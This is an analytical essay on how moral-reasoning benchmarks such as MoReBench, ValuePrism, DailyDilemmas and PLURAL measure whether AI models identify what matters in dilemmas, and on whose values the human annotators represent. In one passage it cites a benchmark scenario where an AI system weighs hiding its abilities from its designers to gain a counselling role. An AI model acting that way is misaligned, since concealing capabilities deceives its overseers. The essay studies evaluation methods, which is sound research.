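The rubrics in *MoReBench* are the closest thing to a large set of lists that people wrote without seeing a model's list. For its 1,000 scenarios, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per scenario. Their instructions were to cover all the important considerations in each rubric without repeating any. A second expert then added whatever seemed to be missing, but started from the first expert's draft and so may also have found it hard to think beyond a finished list.

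A rubric describes what a good answer should do, so it isn't quite a list of considerations. The experts classified only 39% of the criteria as being about whether the answer identifies what matters. The rest are about whether its reasoning is clear and logical and whether its advice is helpful and harmless.

In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan climbing team can push on to the summit and collect data that may help treat people who lack oxygen, or turn back because Alex, the most reliable climber, is showing signs of altitude sickness. Of the rubric's 20 criteria, about eight name a particular consideration, such as the lost medical research, the grant funding, or the possibility that others will get sick if even the strongest climber has. Most of the rest are more general, such as stating a clear conclusion or weighing at least two competing values.

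The rubric includes the fact that Maya, Alex's close friend, wants to continue. It leaves out what Alex wants and whether someone who is already mildly confused can agree to the risk. Alex has the most to lose, so this seems like a real omission, even though one expert wrote the rubric and another reviewed it. A consideration that appears in a model's list but not in the experts' list may therefore be valid.

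*MoReBench* originally used the rubrics to score models' answers to the scenarios. On average, the final answers of 14 models from 2025 met 68.9% of the criteria about identifying what matters, and the best model's met 76.0%. In one scenario, an AI system considers hiding its abilities from its designers so that they will let it counsel patients in crisis. Gemini 2.5 Flash's visible reasoning covered the designers at length but left out the system's obligations to the patients.

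Models may be able to think of the other 31% and still leave it out of their answers. The experts who wrote good answers to 30 of the cases scored only 0.53 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, while the models' final answers averaged about 0.72. The experts were at a disadvantage because they had about 500 words and the models usually wrote more. But their scores show that a trained philosopher's essay can leave out much of what other philosophers think it should cover. A writer may leave out a point because it doesn't fit the essay's argument or because there is no room for it.

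The rubrics may also not detect omissions well. *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, says that the rubrics distinguish bad reasoning from good but are poor at distinguishing medium from high quality. The experts had instructions to miss key considerations in the medium-quality test answers and to analyze all the relevant ones in the high-quality answers. If the rubrics separate these two levels poorly, they are weakest at detecting omissions, which a test of completeness must do well. However, this part of the test covered only 30 cases, so it may have been too small to show the difference.

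### Giving models the experts' task

Zhu and Lazar argued that comparing models' essays with experts' lists is unfair, and had models write rubrics from nearly the same instructions that the experts had received. The results for 100 cases, in percent, were:

| Model | Score of the model's open-ended answers | Experts' points found in the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
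| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The first three are frontier models, among the most capable available at release. Their rubrics captured 84% to 89% of the experts' points, but their answers scored only 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that the models can identify much more of what matters in a case than they include in an answer.

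That conclusion is plausible. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different test. They asked twelve frontier models to apply a moral principle and lay out the steps. Their follow-up experiments suggested that much of the low scoring came from the output format and the task's framing.

But the judge model also applied a different test in each column of the table. It decided whether an answer met the criterion, but for a rubric it decided only whether any entry expressed "the same underlying evaluative point", which is easier to satisfy. For example, a model's rubric can match a criterion about explaining the legal risks of retracting a paper just by having an entry on legal risks, while an answer has to explain them.

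Zhu and Lazar provide a way to estimate how much wording matters. They found 5,181 pairs in which an expert and a model had written the same or nearly the same criterion, and scored the same answer against both. The answers met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the expert's version 81.4% of the time. So wording alone can produce a difference of eight points, close to half of the 18-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6. The eight points come from a different comparison, so they can't simply be subtracted from the 18, but they suggest that listing more considerations explains only part of the gap.

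### Whether the matching tells good lists from bad ones

The small models' scores are a stronger reason to doubt the 84% to 89% figures. LLaMA 3.2 3B is tiny by 2026 standards, yet its rubrics captured 81.2% of the experts' points. The best and worst models in the table differ by only 7.8 percentage points on rubrics, compared with 18.4 on open-ended answers.

Zhu and Lazar think that even small models really do know what matters in a written dilemma. They suggest that models acquire most of their moral knowledge during initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training affects how well they organize that knowledge in an answer.

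But the format also made it easy for the judge to find a match. Each rubric had at least 20 entries, and some entries were as broad as considering the effects on everyone involved. A lenient judge could match such an entry to almost any specific harm.

The formula that corrects for raters who accept bad items also applies here. Suppose the judge correctly marks every real match but also marks half of the points that a rubric doesn't contain as matches. The true share of matches for Claude Opus 4.6 is then (0.89 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 78%, and for LLaMA 3.2 3B it is 62%. The gap between the two models grows from about 8 points to 16. With a false-match rate of 70%, the true shares would be 63% and 37%, and the small model's list would be much worse than it appears.

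Without a baseline from unrelated cases, nobody knows the actual rate. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, has a fairly good record at a related task. When *MoReBench* compared judges, the model's decisions about whether answers met the criteria matched an expert's about as well as a second expert's did. But searching for a point in a list of 20 or more entries creates many more opportunities for a false match.

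Zhu and Lazar's second measurement gives a much lower figure. They used embeddings to compare the experts' points with the models' points in all 500 public cases, first merging similar points within each group and then looking for close matches between the groups. They found that 53.5% of the experts' points had a close match among the models' points.

This measure is too strict. Of the 5,181 pairs that GPT-5.4 accepted as the same or nearly the same, a third fell below the embedding test's similarity threshold. The true share is therefore probably above 53.5%, and it may be below the 89.0% that the lenient judge found for the best model. Narrowing this range would require people to check a sample of the matches.

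### What the models add

Zhu and Lazar also compared the experts' rubrics for 100 cases with those of 11 models to find points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. They counted a point as unique only if neither the embeddings nor GPT-5.4 matched it to a point in the other rubric. The models had 5,748 unique points and the experts had 2,542, which averages to about five for the model and two for the expert in each comparison.

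Zhu and Lazar picked the cases where the embeddings had found the most unmatched expert points. This choice favored the experts, so Zhu and Lazar expect the ratio to be higher over the whole dataset.

In one example, Alex, a music journalist, must decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a beloved band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the expert's rubric mentioned that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist may write the feature if Alex refuses. Only GPT-5.4's rubric mentioned that Alex is a lifelong fan and may be biased, and it also suggested consulting an editor.

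The bandmates and the possible bias both belong on any good list for this case, and each side missed one of them. Consulting an editor is sensible advice, but it isn't a value, right or duty that counts for or against writing the feature. To find out how many of the unique points are of each kind, GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, assigned each point a main label:

| Main label | Experts only | Models only | Ratio |
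|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 | 0.96 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 | 1.68 |
| Role obligations or boundaries | 176 | 173 | 0.98 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 | 4.72 |
| Epistemic humility | 285 | 829 | 2.91 |
| All other labels (the remainder) | 385 | 912 | 2.37 |
| Total | 2,542 | 5,748 | 2.26 |

Most of the models' lead comes from practical wisdom and epistemic humility (recognizing the limits of what one knows). Under the more detailed labels, 816 model-only points are about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, 597 are about framing the dilemma in a balanced way, and 594 are about suggesting practical steps. These are qualities of a good essay and would not belong on a list of what bears on Alex's decision.

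If we count only points labelled as consequences, duties or rights, or roles, the models have 1,448 unique points and the experts have 1,330, a ratio of about 1.1. This may understate the models' contribution, because it leaves out labels such as justice, care and dignity, which clearly belong on such a list. If we exclude only practical wisdom and epistemic humility, the models have 2,360 and the experts have 1,715, a ratio of about 1.4. Even this count omits some useful points, such as that the investigation of the singer is still going on. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that people may dispute whether some of the points found only by the models are substantive moral considerations.

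The models also wrote longer lists. In another sample of 100 cases, the same 11 models averaged about 27 criteria per case and the experts averaged 23. If every shared point appears exactly once on each list, the longer list has as many extra unique points as it has extra entries. The models' lists had about four more entries and about three more unique points, so length could account for the whole lead.

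The results for individual models partly support this. GPT-5.4 wrote 36 criteria per case and had the highest ratio, 4.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 23, about as many as the experts, and had the lowest, 1.63. That is still well above 1, so length doesn't fully explain the ratios. The experts may have repeated themselves more than the model did, so that several of their criteria matched a single one of the model's.

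GPT-5.4's ratio may also be explained by the fact that GPT-5.4 itself classified which points were unique. It may have been more likely to classify its own points as different from the experts' than to classify the experts' points as different from its own. Using a different judge could have tested this.

The models' additions include real considerations. The models made 185 unique points about deception or manipulation, compared with the experts' 23, and 50 about respect for dignity, compared with 4. The experts made more about careers, finances and reputation (152 to 85) and about general duties and rights (101 to 31). Each side tends to overlook different things, which is a better reason to combine the lists than the overall ratio is.

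### A narrower range of values

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It compared the values in the reasons people and models wrote for their moral judgments, and found that the models drew on a narrower range of values than people did. The study used Kaleido to help build its set of 60 value categories.

The two results are compatible, because a model could add five points to each expert's rubric and still rely on the same few kinds of value across cases. The comparisons also favor different sides. Zhu and Lazar compare one expert's rubric with each model's, while a collection of rationales from many people combines their different concerns, so no one person has to think of them all.

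A rationale is also more like an essay than a list, because a person or model explaining why a lie was wrong will usually mention only the one or two reasons that decided it. The narrower range may therefore reflect the values models rely on to reach a verdict rather than all the values they could list. To check, researchers could ask the same models for complete lists on the same dilemmas and sort those into the same 60 categories.

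### The rule against narrow points

The experts' lists also include criteria that Zhu and Lazar think should not be there as written. Models reworded these criteria, 44% of the total, for breaking the benchmark's rule about reflecting what most good answers would include.

Zhu and Lazar give two reasons to doubt that the rewording reflects one model's taste. First, three judge models from different developers all rated the experts' criteria as the least general among those from 15 sources. Second, almost all of the rise in models' scores came from the reworded criteria. For the three strongest models tested this way, the average score rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the reworded criteria but barely changed on the others, from 87.0 to 86.8.

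The agreement between judges is reasonable evidence that the experts' criteria are narrower. The result for the unchanged criteria adds little, because the judge scored the same answers against the same wording and should have reached nearly the same result.

The models' criteria also broke the rule often. GPT-5.4, the strictest of the three judges, failed 31% of them, compared with 48% of the experts' criteria in the same sample, so the rule seems hard for anyone to follow.

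One reason is that the experts' instructions made competing demands. They asked for criteria that most good answers would reflect, but also for criteria that were "highly specific to the moral case". The prompt that Zhu and Lazar used to check the criteria included only the first demand, so the judges weren't told that the experts had also been asked to be specific.

The rule is poorly suited to finding omissions because it favors considerations that most good answers already include, and people rarely overlook those. The expert's rubric included the blameless bandmates and GPT-5.4's did not, and many good answers about the journalist would probably leave them out too. Mentioning them is therefore a poor criterion for grading an essay, but a check for completeness should find them.

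Some of the rewording removed considerations altogether. In one case, a person is deciding whether to take medication that a therapist recommends. An expert's criterion was about the bad precedent of making a habit of ignoring the therapist's advice. The new version is about the importance of the recommendation now that the person's condition is getting worse, and the person's reasons for hesitating. These are good points, but the new version leaves out the one about forming a habit. Chiu and colleagues similarly removed uncommon values from DailyDilemmas when they cut those that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas.

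The rewording also made the criteria too easy to be useful here. If strong models' answers satisfy 96% of them, they can hardly be used to find what the answers have missed. It would be better to keep two lists for each case, one of points that every good answer needs and one of valid points that are easy to miss, and to report the scores separately.

### Picking out what matters from a noisy description

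All these tests start from a description that someone has already simplified. "Robbing for eating" contains almost nothing except the morally important facts, and the word "robbing" signals that property rights are at stake. Descriptions of real situations include many irrelevant details, with no indication of which facts are morally important.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this tidying helps. Six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 short cases from published datasets, including DailyDilemmas. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these tasks.

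A second experiment used 12 new cases that no model could have seen in training. The cases were based on a collection of unpublished stories. GPT-4o removed morally loaded language, and the relevant features were hidden among irrelevant details. The experiment also added responses from professional philosophers.

Kilov and colleagues report the results as log-odds, which convert into the chance that raters would prefer a model's response to an ordinary person's. For identifying the morally relevant features, the chances were as follows, where 50% would be a tie:

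| Model | Published cases | New, noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Four of the six models did better than people on the published cases, and none did worse. On the noisy cases, three did worse and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result changed the most, from slightly ahead of people to clearly behind.

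The noise may not be the only cause. The new cases were also unpublished, so the models could not have learned them in training, and different people wrote and rated the responses. Isolating the effect of noise would have required two versions of each new case, one tidy and one noisy.

The selection of responses also favored the humans. Four to six people answered each published case, and Kilov and colleagues used only the best response, preferring the one with the most extensive and persuasive reasons. For the models, they used the first of five responses. They selected human responses the same way in both experiments, so this can't easily explain why the results reversed, but it means the models did worse than good human responses rather than typical ones.

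The ratings were only moderately consistent. On average, 72% to 73% of raters agreed with the majority about which response was better. With around 8 to 12 raters per comparison, raters choosing at random would have agreed with the majority a little over 60% of the time, since a majority is always at least half.

The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the tasks. This may be because moral training doesn't help much with everyday cases like these, but it may also be because of how the responses were rated. The raters were members of the public who compared two responses without first listing what mattered themselves, so they may not have noticed when both responses missed the same consideration or when only the philosopher raised a subtle one. The same doubt applies to the models' results.

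If the philosophers' result is right, it also weakens the case for treating an expert's list as the standard. One could test this by having ordinary people write rubrics for some of the *MoReBench* cases and checking how many of the experts' points those rubrics include. If they also reach 85%, a high score would be weak evidence that a model can identify what matters as an expert would.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle noise much better. Zhu and Seth Lazar, who also co-wrote this experiment's study, tested newer models but used tidy cases. They accept that a model can write a good rubric and still fail to notice what matters in a messier setting. Repeating the noisy test with current models would take only 12 new stories and a few hundred raters. If people wrote their own lists beforehand from the same noisy descriptions, the experiment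 would also test completeness.

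## Whose judgments the annotators represented

Whether a list looks complete depends on who reads it. If the dinner guest in DailyDilemmas keeps kosher and the dish contains pork, another observant Jew would notice at once that the list lacks religious dietary law, but most other readers would not. The people who judged ValuePrism, DailyDilemmas and the *MoReBench* cases either were mostly American, or the researchers did not record who they were.

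### The people who did the judging

| Judges | Number | Location | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | Not reported | Not reported | Whether someone could find a ValuePrism item reasonable |
| CloudResearch participants | 613 | United States | Whether they personally agreed with a ValuePrism item |
| DailyDilemmas team | Up to 3 | University of Washington | Whether a generated dilemma resembled a Reddit post |
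| Reddit commenters | Commenters on 5 posts | Not recorded | Nothing directly (the team searched their comments for GPT-4's values) |
| *MoReBench* experts | 53 | 10 countries | What a good analysis of a case should cover |

ValuePrism's best-known figure, the 91% unanimous rate, comes from Mechanical Turk workers, the annotators we know least about. Sorensen and colleagues don't report the workers' ages, nationalities or other traits. They also don't say how many workers there were, so several hundred people could have done the roughly 9,000 checks, or a few dozen could have done most of them. If a few dozen did, their habits would affect the ratings of thousands of items.

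For DailyDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit mostly represents Western viewpoints and that the forum they used overrepresents certain ages, genders, levels of wealth and political views. The short actions behind the dilemmas also came from Reddit, so the site supplied both the starting material and the test. A kind of dilemma that is common in Nairobi but rare on Reddit would be missing from both, and the comparison would not show the gap.

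The *MoReBench* experts are the best documented. Of the 53, 29 were from the United States, 9 from the United Kingdom, 6 from Canada, 2 from Australia and 1 from New Zealand. These five English-speaking countries accounted for 47 experts, or 89%. Two experts were from India, and Spain, Finland, Mexico and Korea had one each. None were from Africa or the Middle East. The experts were 74% male, with an average age of 39, and 64% had doctorates.

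A second expert reviewed each rubric and could catch individual oversights, but came from the same pool and so might share the first expert's blind spots. Two American philosophers may disagree about a lot and still both miss a consideration that would be obvious to a grandmother in Seoul.

### What the CloudResearch study found

Of these studies, only the CloudResearch survey was designed to find out whose values the lists represent. Sorensen and colleagues chose CloudResearch because it can recruit people by demographic group, and they tried to reach groups that earlier research had found language models to be biased against. Participants answered the questions about agreement and missing perspectives, and also reported their age, gender, race, political orientation, sexual orientation, religion, how important religion was to them, and education.

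The team collected 31,000 answers about 683 items in 100 situations. The main text reports 613 participants and the appendix 612, but the tables for gender and the other traits each add up to only 468, except the race table, which adds up to 412.

The 468 are probably the people whose answers the team analyzed. The averages for the smallest groups suggest that each person saw ten situations. At about seven items per situation, 468 people would have given about 32,000 answers, close to the reported total, while 613 would have given about 42,000. This doesn't explain what happened to the other 145 people.

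Among the annotators who gave their race, 41% were white and 28% were Black. There were 228 Christians, 98 agnostics and 77 atheists, but only 7 Jews, 7 Buddhists, 3 Hindus and 2 Muslims. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by 241 to 138, counting those who leaned either way. About 61% of the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, and only 14 were 65 or older.

These are the results for some of the groups:

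| Group | People | Agreed with the items | Said a perspective was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 258 | 81.1% | 33.8% |
| Women | 201 | 82.0% | 28.0% |
| White | 168 | 80.5% | 30.8% |
| Black | 115 | 81.7% | 32.1% |
| Asian | 61 | 82.6% | 31.3% |
| Hispanic | 34 | 76.8% | 35.8% |
| Liberal | 102 | 82.6% | 30.2% |
| Conservative | 45 | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Straight | 390 | 81.6% | 29.1% |
| Bisexual | 35 | 82.8% | 56.5% |
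| Aged 18 to 24 | 38 | 79.9% | 18.5% |
| Aged 65 or older | 14 | 77.6% | 57.5% |

Sorensen and colleagues ran two kinds of statistical test on each of the eight traits for both questions, or 32 tests in all. Two gave a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Men were more likely than others to say that a perspective was missing (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely (p = 0.029). But 32 tests should produce one or two such results by chance even if the groups don't differ. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0016, and neither result is significant at that level.

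The team rightly describes this as a failure to find differences and hopes to run a larger survey. Elsewhere in the paper, Sorensen and colleagues go further and describe the bulk of the dataset as "agreed upon human values", on the evidence that a few hundred Americans agreed with most of a sample.

### How precise the group averages are

The gap between liberals and conservatives is 2.6 points. The reported standard errors (estimates of how far an average could be off by chance) are 3.8 points for liberals and 6.0 for conservatives. Together, these are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about 11 points in the conservatives' favor to 17 in the liberals'.

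However, the standard errors look as if the team calculated them as though each person had given one yes/no answer. For the 258 men, that calculation is

√(0.811 × 0.189 / 257) = 0.024

which is exactly the reported figure. But each man gave around 66 answers, which says much more about how often he agrees than a single answer would. The reported standard errors are therefore probably too large.

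Treating all 66 answers as independent would instead make the standard error of the gap between liberals and conservatives too small, because some people say "yes" more readily than others. It would fall from 7.1 points to 0.9, and the 2.6-point gap would look like a clear difference. The correct figure is in between and depends on how much agreement rates vary from person to person. If the standard deviation of those rates is 15 points, for example, the standard error is 2.7 points and the gap could easily be chance. The team could settle this by calculating each person's rate and reporting the spread.

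The smallest groups had too few annotators for any calculation to compensate. The 2 Muslims agreed with 90% of their items, but if each saw ten situations, at least 80 of the 100 situations had no Muslim annotator.

The answers about missing perspectives deserve more attention than they got, because people whose values GPT-4 tends to omit should notice more omissions. Bisexual participants reported a missing perspective almost twice as often as straight participants. The test for sexual orientation compared straight participants with everyone else, so it combined the bisexual participants' rate of 56.5% with a rate of 15.9% among ten lesbian participants. People aged 65 or older reported missing perspectives about three times as often as those under 25.

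With more than fifty groups in the table, some gaps this large could appear by chance, so these two may not appear again in a new sample. Some groups may also be more willing to type a comment. Reading the bisexual and older participants' comments would be a good way to find out, but Sorensen and colleagues don't break the comments down by group.

### Equal averages can hide different objections

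Even equal agreement rates would not show that the lists represent every group equally well. Suppose liberals accept only the first eight claims on a list of ten, and conservatives accept only the last eight. Both groups agree with 80% of the list, but they disagree with each other about four of the claims.

Something like this may have happened in the survey. Sorensen and colleagues list six items on which agreement differed sharply by political orientation. The counts seem to include people who only lean liberal or conservative.

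| Situation | Consideration | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing rich people's land to the poor | Efficiency | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Aiding a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 | Duty to protect life | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | Right to life | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | Personal responsibility | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
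| Hugging someone | Social norms | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |
| Scolding your saintly father at a wedding | Emotional expression | 23 of 29 | 6 of 6 |
| All six | | 86 of 117 (74%) | 43 of 62 (69%) |

The team picked these items because the two groups disagreed about them. The totals still differ by only about four points, since the first three differences and the last three nearly cancel out. An average over 683 items could hide many such disagreements.

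Whether these six are real disagreements is another matter. The fugitive has the most striking split. In all, 11 of the 34 people disagreed that there was a duty to protect life by giving the fugitive food and shelter, and only one of the 11 was liberal. If politics made no difference, the 11 would be a random selection from the 34. The chance of getting at most one liberal would be

[C(17,0) × C(17,11) + C(17,1) × C(17,10)] / C(34,11) = 342,992 / 286,097,760 = 0.0012

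where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.002.

Chance alone should produce one or two splits this extreme, because the team had 683 items to choose from and 683 × 0.0024 is about 1.6. The split would be strong evidence if they had asked only about this item. Some of the other examples are weaker still. Only three conservatives judged the land redistribution. On scolding a father, six out of six people in one group agreed, compared with 23 of 29 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

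A real difference over the fugitive is still plausible. Congress had passed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1850, so the fugitive is probably someone escaping slavery. GPT-4's explanation contains no reference to slavery, only the claim that the duty extends "even to a fugitive". Participants who didn't make the connection may have pictured an escaped criminal. The split would then be about who the fugitive was, not whether there is a duty to protect life.

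A better way to use the existing data would be to shuffle the political labels among the participants, count how many items then show a strong split, and repeat this a thousand times. If the shuffled data typically contain one or two such items and the real data contain thirty, liberals and conservatives object to different things. The same method would work for religion or age, as long as the groups are large enough.

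A typical item had about 23 answers from liberals and 13 from conservatives, so the gap between the two sides on a single item had to be around 27 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Smaller disagreements, such as 85% against 70%, would usually go undetected.

### Which values GPT-4 tends to list

The annotators' views matter more if the model is itself biased. Suppose GPT-4 seldom lists considerations about the sacred, and the annotators seldom think about the sacred either. They will rate the listed items highly, and few will report an omission, so the validation will look fine despite the gap.

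DailyDilemmas gives some idea of GPT-4's slant. Chiu and colleagues sorted its values under five theories from psychology, philosophy and the social sciences. One of them, moral foundations theory, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Fairness was the most common, appearing in 35% of the dilemmas. Purity, which covers discipline, self-improvement, naturalness and spirituality, was noticeably rarer than the other four.

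Among Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half of the values, courage for 22% and patience for 12%. In Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a theory of human motivation, more than 40% of the values were about self-esteem, and few were about physical needs such as food.

Chiu and colleagues also used the World Values Survey, an international study that compares countries on two scales. One runs from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (personal autonomy and quality of life), and the other from traditional to secular values. More of the dilemmas concerned the first scale than the second. English-speaking countries such as the United States score high on self-expression, and the team suggests that GPT-4 may reflect those countries' preferences.

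The result shows a slant, in that GPT-4 wrote relatively little about religion, family and authority. It doesn't show that GPT-4 preferred self-expression to security, because a dilemma about losing one's job is also on the first scale, at the survival end. In a different part of the study, six models had to choose between options and did favor the ones with self-expression values.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern comes from GPT-4. Chiu and colleagues started from actions taken from Reddit, which may already have been mostly about fairness between friends, partners and coworkers. They also dropped rare values, which probably removed many specifically religious ones. They suggest that truthfulness is so common because developers train their models to be honest. To separate these causes, researchers would need people, preferably from several countries, to write values for the same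 dilemmas.

Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that their data could inherit the Western bias that other researchers have found in language models, and that checking it against Reddit may not fix this. They also point out that a dilemma with no clear answer in one place may have one elsewhere, as with adultery, which is illegal in Qatar. They say the topics are generally universal, but this does little to address the bias, because every culture has dilemmas about family and work but people in different cultures bring different considerations to them.

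Sorensen and colleagues similarly worry that GPT-4 may have listed mainly the values of majority groups in ValuePrism, so they had people from varied backgrounds rate the lists. But a member of a minority can agree with every majority value on a list that includes none of the values distinctive to their group. Only the question about missing perspectives could have revealed such omissions, and participants answered it after reading GPT-4's list.

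### Larger and more international pools

The CloudResearch participants all lived in the United States. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much this matters. It used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. Given the survey answers of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, a simple statistical model identified a person's country correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

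This means that the answers differ systematically by country, and that Americans' answers can't be assumed to represent everyone's. Japanese and Brazilian people don't necessarily disagree about most things, though, because many small differences can add up to an accurate guess.

Agarwal and colleagues also reversed the usual order of work by starting PLURAL with people's survey answers, whereas in ValuePrism GPT-4 proposed the values and people judged them afterwards. The team selected 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, age and education. They kept questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should be obedient, and left out those about facts or personal habits. Language models then turned each person's answers into requests for advice, each with one reply the person would presumably like and one they would not.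 This produced about 500,000 examples.

The survey answers are real, but the models wrote the moral arguments in the replies. Someone who ranks family above leisure has not said why, or what would change their mind. When the team checked 50 examples by hand, 98% were faithful to the survey answers. There were some odd details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

To test whether the data were useful, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries. They recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare the new versions' answers with those of other models. Each person saw ten scenarios and chose the answer that was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. People chose the new version over the original Llama model 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in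 Brazil could have been due to chance.

These percentages come from a favorable sample, the 36 scenarios on which an automated score separated the two models most. The evaluators weren't representative either. In India, 53 of the 68 were men and 52 were under 30. In Brazil, 57 of the 75 were men and nobody was 60 or older. The team couldn't run the comparison in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because the recruitment service had too few people there.

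Agarwal and colleagues asked about typical values partly to get around this. A young man in Delhi can report what Indians generally value even if he disagrees. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The team also asked which answer fitted the evaluators' own values but did not use those replies, because the sample was too small to represent a country.

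Asking what is typical can reward stereotypes, as the team acknowledges. It can also reward local detail. In a scenario about a family reunion, the new model suggested a WhatsApp group, and an evaluator called this "quintessentially Indian". The suggestion captures well how Indian families keep in touch, but it isn't a value, right or duty.

Typicality is the wrong test for lists of moral considerations. A list meant to include minority views should include a concern held by a tenth of Indians, even though that concern isn't typical of India. Similarly, Americans in 1851 would probably have said that a duty to help fugitives from slavery wasn't typical of their country's values, but such a list should have included it.

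Training can also remove some of the differences in judgment that a wide pool of annotators provides. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far apart the five countries were on nine cultural dimensions, then how far apart the five trained models were. The models kept only about 18% of the differences between the countries, or 30% with another training method. So a model that learned from people in many countries may still give all of them much the same answer.

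Other datasets with international pools measured different things. PRISM records which chatbot answers people from 75 countries preferred. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, more than 40% of its participants were from the United States or Britain, while India had nine and Brazil one. Community Alignment, a later dataset of the same kind, has 3,500 annotators but covers only five countries. People may prefer an answer because it is clear or polite, so neither dataset isolates the values behind the choice. CIVICS, which Pistilli and colleagues published in 2024, tests the values that models express on socially sensitive topics, not whether people in different cultures would accept a list of considerations or find something missing from it.

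### Experts or the public

*MoReBench* makes the case for a small, expert pool of annotators over a wider one. Unlike a math problem, a moral dilemma has no answer to look up, so someone with experience has to say what good reasoning about it would contain. Philosophers have practice at separating whether a consideration bears on a decision from whether they agree with it, which the CloudResearch question did not separate. The experts also had time to write at least 20 criteria for each case, while the Mechanical Turk workers had about two minutes per list.

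Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a reason is good. Some people in the survey behind PLURAL said that bribery can be justified, or that men should have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues generated arguments for these positions because they wanted to reproduce the survey faithfully, and they leave it to others to decide what to do with the arguments. They also found that training barely changed the models' answers on gender equality. They suggest this is because matching some countries more closely would require answers that current safety training discourages.

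Experts also have blind spots. A separate part of *MoReBench* tests whether models can reason within five moral theories, those of Kant, Bentham, Aristotle, Scanlon and Gauthier. All five belong to Western philosophy, although the project calls this part pluralistic, and Confucian, Buddhist and Islamic ethics are absent. Zhu and Lazar attribute part of the difference between experts' and models' rubrics to how many things matter in most moral problems. If they are right, two people's lists would still be incomplete even if both had more training in philosophy.

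If 5% of people would raise a certain consideration, the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen people would raise it is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With 45 people, about as many as judged each CloudResearch item, the chance is 90%. A larger pool helps only if it includes the people who would raise the consideration. If the 5% are nearly all Muslims or over 65, even a very large pool could miss it if almost none of them are included.

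Sometimes the judgments that matter most are those of the people a situation is about. GPT-4 listed six considerations about giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, and four oppose the gift, mainly because deaf students might not benefit from it. A deaf reader might reply that many deaf people have some hearing, and that others enjoy music through its vibrations. Disability was not among the eight traits in the CloudResearch study, so we can't tell whether any deaf person saw ValuePrism's items.

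Whether experts or the public should judge depends on the question. The ValuePrism prompt specified values "that people may hold". Whether people hold a value is a factual question on which philosophers have no special authority, so a broad sample of the public should judge it. Whether the value counts for or against the action is a moral question. Neither a majority vote nor philosophical training can settle it, though a philosopher may be better at explaining what is wrong with a bad argument.

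It would therefore make sense for a broad group of people to write considerations before they see a model's list, and for experts to edit the results. The experts could merge duplicates, correct explanations and question valence labels. They should not delete an item just because they reject it, or the list would again be limited to what philosophers believe. Views that many people hold but experts consider indefensible, such as the view that men have a greater right to jobs, could stay on the list with the experts' objections attached.

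Finding people for this is harder than paying them. The CloudResearch study cost $3,562.95, or about 11 cents per answer, and having annotators write considerations would cost more than having them tick boxes, but not prohibitively so. Agarwal and colleagues had trouble finding people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The Integrated Values Survey sent trained interviewers to meet people face to face in such countries, which is slower and more expensive than posting a task online.
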